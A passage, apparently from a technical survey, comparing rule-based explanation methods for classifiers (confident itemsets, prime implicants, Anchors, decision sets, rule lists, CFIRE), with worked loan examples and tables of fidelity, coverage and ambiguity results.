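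Those records are enough to show that B makes no difference once A is known, because every record with A = yes and B = no is labelled class 1. CIE discards this pair because "B = no" is not a confident itemset for class 1. If B matched A in every record, only new queries to the classifier could separate the effects of the two features. When Anchors fixes B = yes and copies A from a random record, the precision of "B = yes" is only 0.5.

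Whether the difference matters depends on what the explanation is for. B predicts labels for similar records nearly as well as A, but changing B won't get an applicant a better decision. In a new population where B matches A only 60% of the time, the confidence of "B = yes" could fall to 0.6 without any change in the classifier. Similarly, in the Adult data, an auditor can't tell from the high confidence of "female" for the lower income class whether the network uses sex or responds to marital status and working hours.

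### Conjunctions that guarantee a class

An implicant is a conjunction that guarantees the predicted class for every possible input that satisfies it. It is the exact counterpart of a confident itemset, with a confidence of 1 over all inputs instead of a high confidence over records. A prime implicant is one from which no condition can go without breaking the guarantee. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, used prime implicants to explain single decisions. For an instance x and a classifier f, their explanation is a set z of feature values such that

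- x has all the values in z,
- f(x*) = f(x) for every input x* that has these values, and
- no smaller part of z meets the first two conditions.

Later work calls this an abductive explanation. In the example with A and B, the only explanation for class 1 is "A = yes", which doesn't include B.

The loan data show how much can depend on a single input. The missing applicant has a home and a missed payment but no job, and the prime implicants differ with the classifier's label for that applicant:

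| Label for the missing input | Prime implicants for risky | Prime implicants for safe |
|---|---|---|
| risky | missed payment; no job, no home | job, no missed payment; home, no missed payment |
| safe | no job, no home; no home, missed payment; job, missed payment | job, no missed payment; home, no missed payment; no job, home |

All the prime implicants of a class together determine its decision region. The full set of feature values of any input in the class is an implicant. Removing conditions from it for as long as the guarantee holds leaves a prime implicant that the input still satisfies. No input of another class can satisfy a prime implicant of this class, so an input belongs to the class exactly when it satisfies at least one of them. With the complete list for every class, one can find every pair of neighbouring inputs with different labels. This would justify step 4 of the argument,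 but only for a complete list of guaranteed conjunctions.

A shorter list can recover the region. In the second row of the table, "no job, no home" and "job, missed payment" cover all risky inputs. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020) calls such a list a prime implicant cover and warns that it can leave explanations incomplete. For an applicant with no job, no home and a missed payment, this cover includes one reason for the label but omits another, "no home, missed payment".

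The complete list can be enormous. Consider a classifier that answers "yes" if at least 11 of 20 yes-or-no features hold. Any 11 of them form a prime implicant, so there are

C(20, 11) = 167,960

prime implicants for "yes", and no cover can omit any of them. In the worst case, the numbers grow even faster. *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024) cites a result that some formulas with n variables have on the order of 3ⁿ/n prime implicants, more than the 2ⁿ possible inputs.

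Finding one prime implicant for one instance is much easier. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, developed a method for any model that one can write as a set of constraints for an automated solver. A common procedure works by deletion:

1. Start with all the feature values of the instance.
2. Leave out one value and ask the solver whether any input with the remaining values gets a different label.
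3. If no such input exists, drop the value for good. Otherwise, put it back.
4. Stop after trying each value once.

One pass is enough because removing conditions can only weaken a guarantee, so a value that was necessary at an earlier step remains necessary after others are removed. In the example with 20 features, if 14 hold, the procedure drops the six that don't hold and three of the others, and returns the remaining 11. Depending on the order in which it checks the features, it could return any of 364 equally valid explanations.

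For a linear classifier, step 2 needs no difficult search. In *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs*, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) give every feature outside the conjunction the value that most favours a rival class, then check whether the predicted class still scores highest. They apply this to a graph neural network whose scores are linear in its inputs, such as the words of a document and of the documents linked to it. They then train decision trees on the resulting explanations to get rules for the whole model. The trees are approximations, so the rules lose the guarantee. They report fidelity up to 30.2% higher than that of LogicXGNN, an earlier rule-based method, with up to 83.8% fewer rules.

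Every path to a leaf in a decision tree is an implicant, a conjunction that guarantees the leaf's prediction. But *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that a path can contain unnecessary conditions. For example, a tree for the loan data might test missed payments, then the job, then the home. The path "no missed payment, no job, home" leads to "safe", although "no missed payment, home" would be enough.

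Unlike CIE, these methods need a description of the model's inner workings, so they don't explain a black box in the sense used here.

### Relaxing the guarantee

One way to shorten the explanations is to allow exceptions. *On Computing Relevant Features for Explaining NBCs* (2022) defines a δ-relevant set as a set S of features for which

Pr(f(x) = c | x has the instance's values on S) ≥ δ

where c is the predicted class. With δ = 1, this is a guarantee over all inputs. With a lower δ, it has the same form as confidence, and δ plays the part of min_conf. The difference is in the probabilities. The definition assumes that features are independent and that all their values are equally likely, whereas CIE uses the frequencies in the data. For the classifier that reads only A, "B = yes" has a probability of 0.5 under this definition and a confidence of 0.95.

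Allowing exceptions makes the search harder. Suppose the missing loan applicant is safe. Then three of the four possible inputs with a missed payment are risky, which gives a probability of 0.75. Adding the condition "home" lowers the probability to 0.5, because one of the two remaining inputs is safe. Since a longer conjunction can be less reliable than a shorter one, deleting conditions one at a time can now stop at a set even when a smaller one would do.

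Finding the smallest δ-relevant set is hard for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines a search over many candidates with a count over exponentially many inputs for each. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) therefore considers exact computation unlikely to be feasible in practice. The hardness result applies to classifiers expressed as general logical circuits, and researchers study particular types, such as naive Bayes classifiers, to find easier cases.

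Another way is to require the guarantee only for a sample. A conjunction is sufficient relative to a set of instances if all instances in the set that satisfy it have the same label. Database researchers call a minimal set of features with this property a relative key. Any CIE itemset with a confidence of 1 is sufficient relative to the dataset, but not necessarily minimal. In the loan table, "no home, missed payment" is sufficient, but so is "missed payment" alone.

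Checking such a conjunction takes a single pass through the data. Finding the shortest one is computationally hard in general, because it requires choosing the fewest conditions such that every instance with a different label fails at least one of them, which is the set cover problem. The guarantee is also weaker when the sample is smaller. A conjunction that is sufficient for a large sample is sufficient for any part of it, but adding one applicant can invalidate it.

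Marques-Silva, Lefebre-Lobaina and Martinez (2025), in *Efficient and Rigorous Model-Agnostic Explanations*, build on this approach and use logical methods to explain samples of a classifier's behaviour. They argue that applying these methods to the model itself scales poorly, produces long explanations, and requires details of the model that may reveal sensitive information. They use observations similar to CIE's, but claim rigour only for the sample.

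A third option is to exclude impossible inputs. If every husband in a population is male, an explanation need not hold for husbands recorded as female. *Abductive explanations of classifiers under constraints* (2024) defines explanations that respect such constraints and compares them by coverage. Some explanations cover the same inputs, and the paper proposes keeping only one from each such group.

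Taking constraints between features into account makes explanations shorter, but it blurs the distinction between features that predict the classifier's output and features the output depends on. If "A = yes" is sufficient for a prediction and B always equals A, then "B = yes" is also sufficient and has the same coverage. A method that keeps only one of them could keep "B = yes", even though the classifier never reads B.

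### Checking anchors against all inputs

Two formal checks have tested how far the conjunctions that Anchors finds are from being guarantees. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019), the classifiers were boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, here 50 per class with a depth of three. For each explanation, a solver looked for an input that satisfied the conjunction but got a different label. The paper calls an explanation "optimistic" if such a counterexample exists. It applied the same test to the features that LIME selected:

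| Dataset | Optimistic explanations, Anchors | Optimistic explanations, LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 61.3% |
| Lending | 3.0% | 24.0% |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 94.1% |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 71.9% |
| German Credit | 99.7% | 85.3% |

This is a severe test, because one counterexample among millions of inputs is enough to fail it. By definition, an anchor can have up to 5% exceptions, and LIME's weights come with no guarantee of sufficiency. The results show that most anchors on four of the five datasets are not implicants, but they don't show how common the exceptions are.

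Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, measured the exceptions. They trained binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations are all either −1 or 1, so that a logical formula can represent the whole network. For Adult, the formula had about 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. They combined it with the anchor's conditions and a description of the valid inputs, and computed

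precision = (inputs that satisfy the anchor and get the predicted label) / (inputs that satisfy the anchor)

An approximate model counter, a program that estimates the number of solutions of a formula, supplied both numbers. The researchers explained 300 randomly chosen instances from each dataset. Anchors reported an average precision of about 0.99, but the counts were much lower:

| Dataset | Average gap, all inputs | Average gap, inputs near the instance |
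|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

An input counted as near the instance if it satisfied the anchor and differed in at most half of the remaining features. On Adult, the average precision over all inputs was therefore only about 0.65.

Narodytska and colleagues conclude that Anchors' estimates are unrealistically high for several datasets, but part of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. The count weights every combination of feature values equally, including combinations that no person has. Anchors copies the free features from real records, which gives common combinations more weight.

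The check shows that the decision boundary often passes through an anchor's box, and that on Adult about a third of the box can lie on the other side. This is the relevant figure for a claim about decision boundaries, because a boundary divides all inputs, not just the common ones. The check doesn't show that Anchors misestimates precision under its own distribution.

### Widening guaranteed conjunctions

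Guaranteed conjunctions have the opposite problem and can be too narrow to be useful. In the diagonal example, neither value in the instance x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.8 guarantees class 1 by itself, so the abductive explanation includes both and describes a single point.

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (2023) replaces each value with the largest set of values that preserves the guarantee. It widens a range in small increments and checks the guarantee each time. In *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026) present Onestep, which instead computes each limit directly by using a solver to find the nearest value at which the prediction can change.

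In the example, Onestep first keeps x₂ at 0.8 and widens x₁ to the range from 0.2 to 1. Because x₁ may now be as low as 0.2, x₂ can't go below 0.8, so Onestep can widen it only to the range from 0.8 to 1. The resulting box covers 16% of the square.

Their other method, Twostep, widens the ranges in two rounds. With its parameter at 0.5, the first round widens each range only half as far as possible. In the example, this gives x₁ the range 0.4 to 0.8 and x₂ the range 0.7 to 0.9. The second round extends them to 0.3 to 1 and 0.7 to 1, a box that covers 21% of the square.

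Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2025), in *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles*, look for the explanation that applies most broadly, because a person will usually receive only one. In the example, this would be the box where both features range from 0.5 to 1. It covers 25% of the square, the most that any guaranteed box for class 1 can cover, and leaves out half of the class.

With more features, the boxes shrink quickly relative to the data. Rocha Filho and colleagues tested their methods on 12 datasets, with a linear classifier and a small neural network. The following table shows how many instances an average Twostep explanation covered, including the one it explained:

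| Dataset | Features | Instances | Covered, linear classifier | Covered, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 4 | 748 | 521 | 162 |
| Banknote Authentication | 4 | 1,372 | 51 | 34 |
| Pima (diabetes) | 8 | 768 | 14 | 8.8 |
| Glass | 9 | 214 | 26 | 2.3 |
| Wine | 13 | 178 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Breast Cancer | 30 | 569 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Ionosphere | 34 | 351 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The largest average improvement over Onestep was 72.6%, for the neural network on Glass, but that was an increase from 1.5 to only 2.5 instances. On the datasets with the most features, a guaranteed explanation typically applied only to the recorded instance it explained. By comparison, CIE's item "private employment" covers about 70% of the Adult records, but its confidence is 0.78. A conjunction over many features can rarely be both broad and exact near a boundary that depends on all of them.

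Computation is another limit. The neural networks in these experiments had one hidden layer with as many neurons as features, and explanations took up to about five seconds. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report that exact methods for tree ensembles often fail to scale as the number and depth of the trees increase. They use ensembles of rules instead, which have a simpler structure.

A guarantee also does not show how close an instance is to the boundary. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that, for boosted trees, one abductive explanation can cover instances of the same class that the model classifies with near certainty and others that it classifies with high uncertainty. In the diagonal example, the box with both features from 0.5 to 1 contains both (1, 1), the class 1 input farthest from the boundary, and (0.5, 0.5), which lies on the boundary.

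## Coverage, gaps and contradictions between itemsets

Guaranteed conjunctions often apply only to the instance they explain. Confident itemsets face a milder version of the same trade-off, because adding an item can never widen an itemset's coverage. Moradi and Samwald's itemsets for the lower income class in Adult show how much coverage an extra item can cost:

| Itemset | Confidence | Share of the class it covers |
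|---|---|---|
| private employment | 0.783 | 71.5% |
| private employment, female | 0.907 | 28.5% |
| private employment, female, no capital loss | 0.913 | 27.8% |
| some college | 0.817 | 24.3% |
| some college, 31–45 hours a week | 0.816 | 14.2% |

Adding "female" to "private employment" raises confidence by 0.12 but cuts coverage by more than half. Adding the working hours to "some college" cuts coverage by two fifths without raising confidence. Long conjunctions cover very few instances. If ten independent conditions each hold for half of all instances, all ten hold together for one instance in 1,024.

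Several narrow itemsets can cover a lot between them. Suppose an explanation of the loan classifier consists of "missed payment" and "no job, no home" for risky, and "job, home" for safe:

| Part of the explanation | Applicants it matches | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment | 14–16 | 3/16 |
| no job, no home | 11–13, 16 | 4/16 |
| job, home | 1–4, 14 | 5/16 |
| both risky itemsets | 11–16 | 6/16 |
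| all three itemsets | 1–4, 11–16 | 10/16 |

The coverages of the three itemsets add up to 12/16, but the whole set covers only 10/16 because applicants 14 and 16 each match two itemsets.

CIE's coverage measure for a class counts only the instances that the classifier put in that class. The risky itemsets cover six of six applicants, and the safe itemset covers four of ten. The measure leaves out applicant 14, whom the safe itemset matches but the classifier labelled risky. Itemsets can therefore cover a whole class and still match many instances outside it. For example, "no missed payment" covers all ten safe applicants but also matches three risky ones.

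### Gaps and default classes

Applicants 5 to 10 match none of the three itemsets. The version of CIE for disease-treatment texts assigns the most frequent class to such instances, which is "safe" in the loan table. This default is right for all six applicants, so the explanation has a fidelity of 16/16. With "risky" as the default, the same itemsets would have a fidelity of 10/16.

In general,

fidelity = c × a + (1 − c) × d

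where c is the coverage of the whole set, a is the fidelity on the covered instances, and d is the share of uncovered instances to which the classifier gives the default class. A single fidelity score doesn't reveal any of the three.

Moradi and Samwald report a fidelity of 0.917, but not the coverage, on the disease-treatment texts when the classifier was BioBERT, a language model trained on biomedical text. If every passage matched an itemset, the itemsets were right 91.7% of the time. But if the default was right for half of the uncovered passages, itemsets that were always right could have reached the same score by covering only 83% of the passages. If the default was right for 80% of the uncovered passages, they could have done so by covering 59%. The same uncertainty affects the class-wise explanations, whose fidelity rises from 0.698 with ten itemsets per class to 0.890 with fifty.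 It may rise because the larger explanations describe the classifier more accurately, or only because they leave fewer passages to the default.

The choice of default class also affects fidelity. *PyIDS* (Filip and Kliegr, 2019), an implementation of Interpretable Decision Sets, offers two options: the majority class of all training instances, or the majority class of those that no rule covers. Suppose an explanation has only the safe itemsets "job, no missed payment" and "home, no missed payment", which cover exactly the ten safe applicants. The first option labels the other six "safe" and gives a fidelity of 10/16. The second labels them "risky" and gives 16/16, although the explanation contains no reason for that label.

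Some methods deliberately leave the negative class without rules. In *Bayesian Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (2016), an instance is classified as positive if it satisfies at least one rule and negative otherwise. This keeps the model short, but someone who receives a negative decision learns only that no positive rule applied.

An evaluation should therefore report coverage and fidelity on covered instances, as well as overall fidelity. The three loan itemsets have a coverage of 0.63 and a fidelity of 1.00 on the instances they cover. Neither measure is enough by itself. For example, "missed payment" alone also has a fidelity of 1.00 where it applies, but it applies to only 19% of applicants.

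High coverage can also come from itemsets that are only weakly associated with a class. In Adult, almost every person matches "no capital loss", which has a lift of only 1.02. On the TREC questions, the classes are so small that very common words can't reach a min_conf of 0.7 for an average class, so a question containing only such words may match no itemset.

### When itemsets of different classes match

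Coverage can bring contradictions. With min_conf at 0.5, eleven of the sixteen loan applicants match confident itemsets of both classes. Applicant 5, for example, has a job, which counts towards safe, but no home, which counts towards risky. CIE adds up the confidences for each class and shows the losing class next to the winning one.

Raising min_conf to 0.7 reduces the number of applicants with contradictions from eleven to two, but it also lowers CIE's fidelity from 15/16 to 12/16. Applicants 11 to 13 have neither a job nor a home, and the classifier labelled them risky. The risky itemsets that matched them no longer qualify, so they match only "no missed payment", which is an itemset for safe. CIE now gets all three wrong without showing any competing evidence.

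This supports Moradi and Samwald's objection to methods that filter out overlapping rules. They think a main goal of an explanation is to show where a model's or dataset's decision boundaries are uncertain. A developer who knows the uncertain regions can restrict the model's behaviour there.

Removing overlap is meant to give the reader one usable answer. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) argues that overlapping rules create ambiguity and require a strategy for resolving conflicts. A reader who doesn't know that strategy can't tell what the rules predict where they conflict. Lakkaraju and colleagues likewise want an explanation to give a unique reason for the classifier's behaviour in each part of the feature space.

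Contradictory itemsets also don't necessarily mean that the classifier is uncertain. Applicant 14 matches three safe itemsets only because they leave out the missed payment, which decides the label. *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets* (2021) gives two valid decision sets for the same small dataset, one without overlapping rules and one in which two rules apply whenever the weather is warm and the television programme is good. Overlap can therefore depend on how one describes the data.

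One could test whether CIE's contradictions reveal a classifier's uncertainty by checking whether the margin between the two scores is smaller where the classifier's probabilities are close. Moradi and Samwald don't report such a test.

### Penalties in decision sets

Interpretable Decision Sets measures the overlap between two rules by the number of instances that both cover. Filip and Kliegr summarise the seven parts of its objective, which rewards few rules, few conditions, little overlap between rules of the same class, little overlap between rules of different classes, at least one rule for as many classes as possible, few incorrect matches, and many instances that at least one rule labels correctly. Each part has its own weight, so a user can tolerate overlap between rules that give the same label while penalising overlap between rules that give different labels.

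The method starts from frequent itemsets but sets no minimum confidence. It turns each itemset into one candidate rule per class, so "no home" would yield one rule for risky and another for safe. If several selected rules match an instance, the prediction comes from the rule with the highest F1 score, which combines a rule's precision with the share of its class that it covers. To reproduce the predictions, a reader must therefore check the rules in order of F1, much as in a rule list.

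Penalising overlap takes a lot of computation because the program must compare every pair of candidate rules, and 1,000 candidates make 499,500 pairs. Filip and Kliegr found that neither their implementation nor the original could handle open datasets about as large as those in the original experiments. They also found that the recommended search, which is partly random, can return quite different rule sets when it is repeated.

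MUSE uses decision sets on two levels. Outer conditions divide the feature space into regions, and inner rules describe the classifier's behaviour in each region. Users can choose the features for the outer conditions, such as smoking and exercise in a model that predicts depression. For the loan classifier, an explanation could be:

- If the applicant has a job: a missed payment leads to risky, no missed payment to safe.
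- If the applicant has no job: a home leads to safe, no home to risky.

MUSE treats this as four rules, each with an outer condition, an inner condition and a class. Its objective uses the following measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Loan explanation |
|---|---|---|
| disagreement | instances that a rule matches but the classifier labels differently, summed over rules | 0 |
| ruleoverlap | instances that satisfy two rules, summed over pairs of rules | 0 |
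| cover | instances that satisfy at least one rule | 16 |
| numpreds | conditions in all rules, with outer conditions counted once per rule | 8 |
| featureoverlap | features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner one | 0 |
| size | rules | 4 |
| maxwidth | conditions in the longest outer or inner part | 1 |
| numdsets | different outer conditions | 2 |

Let N be the number of instances, m and n the numbers of candidate outer and inner conjunctions, and w the number of conditions in the longest candidate. MUSE maximises

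λ₁(2wmn − numpreds) + λ₂(wmn − featureoverlap) + λ₃(N(mn)² − ruleoverlap) + λ₄ cover + λ₅(Nmn − disagreement)

subject to size ≤ ε₁, maxwidth ≤ ε₂ and numdsets ≤ ε₃. The weights λ set the balance between the terms, and the experiments used limits of 20 rules, seven conditions and five outer conditions. Unlike Interpretable Decision Sets, MUSE penalises all overlaps equally, whether or not the rules agree on the class.

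If the weights were equal, an explanation with no rules would easily meet the search's guarantee of about one fifth of the optimum, as with CIE. With 1,000 instances and 100 candidates of each kind, the constant N(mn)² is 100 billion, while cover adds at most 1,000.

If no rule matches an instance, MUSE assigns the classifier's majority label among the uncovered training instances. If several match, it uses the rule that agrees with the classifier most often. Both cases were rare in Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, where the explanations from MUSE and Interpretable Decision Sets covered 95% to 98% of instances and had overlaps of 1% to 2%. These figures partly reflect how the weights were tuned, which required at least 95% coverage and at most 5% overlap on a validation set.

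Rules that never overlap can hide a gap in the data. The loan explanation labels the one missing type of applicant, with a home and a missed payment but no job, as safe, although no record supports this. The overlapping rules "missed payment, therefore risky" and "home, therefore safe" would have given conflicting answers for this applicant, which would at least have warned the reader of a problem.

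### The order of rule lists

A rule list can't contradict itself because an instance gets the label of the first rule it satisfies. Bayesian Rule Lists learns such lists using prior probabilities that favour short lists with short rules. CORELS searches for a list with the best balance of accuracy and length, and proves that the list is optimal. Both methods choose their rules from conjunctions found in advance.

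Each rule also requires all earlier rules to fail, so the unstated conditions can multiply. If an earlier rule has the single condition "missed payment", its failure adds one condition, "no missed payment". If an earlier rule is "no job, no home", it fails when the applicant has a job or a home, which gives two ways to satisfy the later rule. After nine rules with two conditions each, writing out the tenth in full can take 2⁹, or 512, separate conjunctions.

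The final "else" gives every rule list full coverage. Lakkaraju and colleagues credit rule lists with zero overlap and complete cover, the best possible values on both measures. However, the "else" serves the same purpose as the default label of a decision set, so this 100% isn't comparable with the 95% to 98% for decision sets. A fair comparison would exclude the instances that reach the "else".

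Lakkaraju and colleagues also showed 33 participants explanations of a neural network that diagnoses depression. Each participant saw one type of explanation and answered five questions about the network's behaviour:

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| Bayesian rule list | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

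Readers may have taken longer with rule lists because they had to keep earlier rules in mind. But all three explanations had little or no overlap, so the study doesn't show whether removing overlap helps readers. The differences in accuracy are also uncertain because each group had only about 11 people.

### Boxes from closed itemsets

CFIRE accepts some overlap in exchange for short descriptions of every class. It explains classifiers of tabular data, and its itemsets contain features instead of feature values. For each class, it proceeds as follows:

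1. Ask a local explainer, such as LIME, which features mattered for each instance that the classifier put in the class. Keep every feature with more than 1% of the total importance.
2. Find the closed sets of features that were important together in at least 1% of these instances.
3. For each feature set, draw the smallest box around the instances that support it. If the box contains too many instances of other classes, use a decision tree to split it into smaller boxes.
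4. Select boxes greedily, aiming to cover all instances of the class with as few boxes as possible.

Considering only closed sets saves a lot of work. In a small example in *CFIRE* with five features and six instances, only seven of the 19 frequent feature sets are closed. The boxes don't extend beyond the observed values, so new instances can fall outside all of them.

The experiments covered 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks trained on each. CFIRE ran with three local explainers, LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients, and kept the rules that were most accurate on the data used to build them. One comparison gave Anchors the same number of rules as CFIRE, and another let it add rules until it reached its maximum coverage. In these results, precision is the share of correct labels where a rule applies, while the F1 score also falls when instances match no rule. The following table compares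 CFIRE with unlimited Anchors on six of the datasets:

| Dataset | CFIRE: F1 | Precision | Rules | Unlimited Anchors: F1 | Precision | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 0.93 | 0.94 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| HELOC (credit) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 14.0 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 68.5 |
| Spambase | 0.87 | 0.90 | 9.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 21.7 |
| Diggle | 0.85 | 0.99 | 9.6 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 16.8 |
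| Wine | 0.66 | 0.85 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 10.4 |
| Vehicle | 0.55 | 0.61 | 19.5 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 36.6 |

With no limit on the number of rules, Anchors had a higher F1 score than CFIRE on eight of the 14 datasets and a lower one on five. Anchors usually needed more rules, 2.2 times as many on average. When both methods had the same number of rules, CFIRE had the higher F1 score on 13 datasets. On HELOC, Anchors with limited rules had a precision of 0.80 but an F1 score of only 0.56, which shows that a few precise rules can leave much of a classifier unexplained.

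The study also tested whether each method produced at least one rule for every class and did better than chance. CFIRE failed this test on 13 of 700 networks, limited Anchors on 564 and unlimited Anchors on 65. CFIRE's main weakness was coverage when there were more than two classes. On Wine, its rules were right 85% of the time where they applied, but gaps in coverage lowered its F1 score to 0.66.

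CFIRE's boxes for different classes can also overlap. In one explanation for Blood Transfusion, the rule for people who did not donate in a certain period requires a total amount of donated blood between 250 and 4,250. The rule for donors requires a total between 1,250 and 8,500 and a last donation one to four months earlier. Someone who has donated a total of 3,000 and last donated three months ago satisfies both rules. CFIRE then uses the more accurate rule instead of adding up votes.

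### Pruning

In *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2026) measured ambiguity as the share of test instances that match rules of more than one class. They used 2,100 rule models, one for each pairing of the 700 networks with the three local explainers.

Ambiguity ranged from 2% to 88%, depending on the dataset and the explainer. On HELOC, it was 79% with KernelSHAP, 30% with LIME and 29% with Integrated Gradients, though the F1 scores were nearly the same (0.87, 0.87 and 0.85). The three sets of rules described the same 50 networks, so most of the overlap found with KernelSHAP can't be a property of the classifiers. This weakens the argument that overlapping rules indicate where a classifier is uncertain. On a dataset of steel plate faults, ambiguity was about 50% with all three explainers, so some overlap may still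 come from the task or the networks.

To reduce ambiguity, Müller and colleagues count each rule's wins, the instances for which it is the most accurate matching rule and so decides the label. They remove rules with no wins, then those with one win, and so on, as long as accuracy on the data used to build the rules stays within a tolerance. (Followed literally, the printed loop would remove nothing at a tolerance of zero, because it requires accuracy to exceed the original value. The results show that the actual program did remove rules.)

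A set of five rules for the loan table shows how this works:

| Rule | Confidence | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| missed payment, therefore risky | 1.00 | applicants 14–16 |
| no job and no home, therefore risky | 1.00 | applicants 11–13 |
| home, therefore safe | 0.86 | applicants 1–4, 9, 10 |
| job, therefore safe | 0.80 | applicants 5–8 |
| no missed payment, therefore safe | 0.77 | none |

Applicant 16 satisfies both risky rules, and the table counts this applicant under the first. The last rule matches 13 applicants but never determines a label. Removing it reduces the contradictions from five applicants to two and leaves all sixteen labels unchanged. The remaining two, applicants 14 and 15, each have a missed payment and a job.

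The average changes across the 2,100 models were as follows:

| Tolerance | Local explainer | Number of rules | Ambiguity | F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | KernelSHAP | −15.5% | −20.6% | −0.01% |
| 0 | LIME | −7.6% | −9.0% | −0.01% |
| 0 | Integrated Gradients | −4.6% | −5.4% | +0.05% |
| 5% | KernelSHAP | −45.4% | −47.0% | −0.04% |
| 5% | LIME | −36.6% | −31.7% | −0.06% |
| 5% | Integrated Gradients | −31.1% | −32.3% | −0.09% |

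At a tolerance of 5%, pruning removed about a third to nearly half of the rules with almost no loss on the test data. The changes are relative, so a 47% reduction would lower an ambiguity of 80% to about 42%. The changes varied widely between models, with standard deviations of 35 to 38 percentage points for ambiguity at this tolerance. On the three-class AutoUniv dataset, 30% to 50% of instances remained ambiguous.

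Removing a rule without wins can't create a gap in the data used for pruning, because the rule that decides each label stays in place, but removing a rule with a few wins can create one. For example, if pruning also removed "job, therefore safe" from the loan rules, applicants 5 to 8 would match no rule. Müller and colleagues don't report coverage separately, so their results don't show how many contradictions turned into gaps.

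## The fidelity reported for confident itemsets

The evidence that CIE reproduces a classifier's labels better than other explainers comes from three papers by Moradi and Samwald from 2020 and 2021. One uses general datasets and two use biomedical text. All three compare the fidelity of CIE, LIME and MUSE, and CIE scores highest in nearly every comparison.

### Single predictions

For the general experiments, Moradi and Samwald used three tabular datasets and three collections of text:

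| Dataset | Content | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | more than 48,000 demographic records | 2 |
| Compas | more than 37,000 records of defendants | 3 |
| Thyroid Disease | biomarkers of more than 2,000 people | 2 |
| TREC | more than 6,000 questions | 50 |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) | more than 200,000 phrases from film reviews | 5 |
| SMS Spam Collection | more than 5,000 text messages | 2 |

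On each table, they trained a neural network, a support vector machine and gradient-boosted decision trees. For the texts, they used an LSTM, a neural network that reads a text word by word.

On Adult, CIE's fidelity was between 0.894 and 0.917, depending on the classifier. LIME scored 0.840 to 0.853 and MUSE 0.861 to 0.882. On the TREC questions, CIE scored 0.925, LIME 0.859 and MUSE 0.754. On the thyroid data, LIME averaged slightly higher than CIE, 0.883 to 0.880.

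The Adult scores look less impressive next to the base rate. The neural network put about 76% of the records in the lower income class, so always predicting that class gives a fidelity of about 0.76. CIE, at 0.917, makes roughly two thirds fewer errors than this, and MUSE, at 0.882, makes about half as many. Moradi and Samwald don't give the shares of the two classes in the thyroid data, "sick" and "negative". If the classifiers labelled 90% of the people "negative", always predicting "negative" would give a higher fidelity than either CIE or LIME. TREC is a harder test because always predicting the same class is unlikely to give a high fidelity when there are 50 classes.

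### Whole classes

For class-wise explanations, Moradi and Samwald added two simple baselines. Greedy picks the features with the greatest effect on the choice of label, and Random picks features at random. LIME explains only single predictions, so they collected its explanations for all instances of a class and kept the most frequent features, up to 10 for tables and 50 for text. The scores for tables are averages over the three classifiers:

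| Dataset | CIE | LIME, largest size | MUSE | Greedy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.851 | 0.807 | 0.842 | 0.747 | 0.469 |
| Compas | 0.842 | 0.811 | 0.829 | 0.729 | 0.442 |
| Thyroid Disease | 0.829 | 0.837 | 0.800 | 0.736 | 0.485 |
| TREC | 0.887 | 0.857 | 0.780 | 0.789 | 0.507 |
| SST | 0.859 | 0.841 | 0.773 | 0.773 | 0.478 |
| SMS Spam | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.765 | 0.777 | 0.452 |

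CIE beats the better of LIME and MUSE by 0.9 percentage points on Adult, 1.3 on Compas and 1.8 to 3.7 on the text datasets, but trails by 0.8 on the thyroid data. These leads are small, and LIME's scores were still rising at the largest explanation size on all six datasets. On TREC, for example, LIME went from 0.604 with 10 words per class to 0.850 with 40 and 0.857 with 50. Moradi and Samwald don't state how large the CIE explanations were for these scores.

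MUSE did no better than Greedy on any of the texts. This fits the paper's argument that frequent words describe text classes poorly, but it also makes MUSE a weak baseline on text.

The Random scores are hard to interpret. They stay close to 0.5 whether there are two classes or 50, although guessing among 50 equally common classes would be right only 2% of the time. If the random words come from a class's own questions, they carry some information about that class, but this doesn't explain why they would work slightly better with 50 classes of questions than with two classes of messages.

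### Size and fidelity

Making an explanation longer can often raise its fidelity. *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) therefore argues against comparing methods at a single point on the trade-off between fidelity and interpretability. Moradi and Samwald varied the size of the explanations from 5 to 50 itemsets per class. They counted each feature with its weight as one unit for LIME and each rule as one unit for MUSE. At equal size, CIE had the highest fidelity on every dataset except one of the tabular ones.

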